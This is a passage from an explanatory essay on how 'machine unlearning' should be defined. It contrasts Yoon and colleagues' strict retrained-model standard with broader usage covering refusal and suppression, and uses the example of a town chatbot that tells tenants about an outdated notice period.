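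Knowledge that is suppressed but not removed may matter less in a hosted chatbot than in a model anyone can download. Tenants can't retrain the town's chatbot or change its numerical precision, and nobody is trying to extract an old notice period from it. If the suppression lasted through later updates, it would protect tenants from the wrong answer.

### What should count as unlearning

Yoon and colleagues want researchers to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match a model retrained without a specified set of data. They would name other methods for what they do, such as suppression, editing, refusal or filtering. Their main complaint is that many tests count a low score on questions about the data to be forgotten as success, so a model that refuses to answer does well. A retrained model might still answer some of those questions from other sources, and by their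 standard an unlearned model should do the same.

Their standard also requires more than making a model refuse a list of questions. Suppose a developer trained a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission. Making the model refuse those problems would leave the general skill it had gained from the solutions. If a model retrained without the solutions would lack that skill, the unlearned model has to lose it too, even though most users would consider that a step backward.

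The survey by Ren and colleagues also takes the retrained model as the ideal, but it uses "unlearning" more broadly, to include refusal training and even changes to the prompt. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge practical reasons for this broader use, since keeping private or dangerous material out of a model's answers is often enough, and retraining a leading model for comparison may be impossible. But they argue that difficulty is no reason to redefine the goal, and suggest comparing with a smaller retrained model or a version saved before the data was added. They would accept "unlearning" as a general term if researchers added labels such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" and tested each kind against the claim made for it.

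The stricter usage seems better when someone has asked a company to erase their data, because otherwise a refusal to answer could be mistaken for deletion. It is less helpful to the town, because a model could fully meet Yoon and colleagues' definition and still give tenants the wrong answer of 30 days, while a crude suppression method that didn't meet the definition might at least stop that answer.
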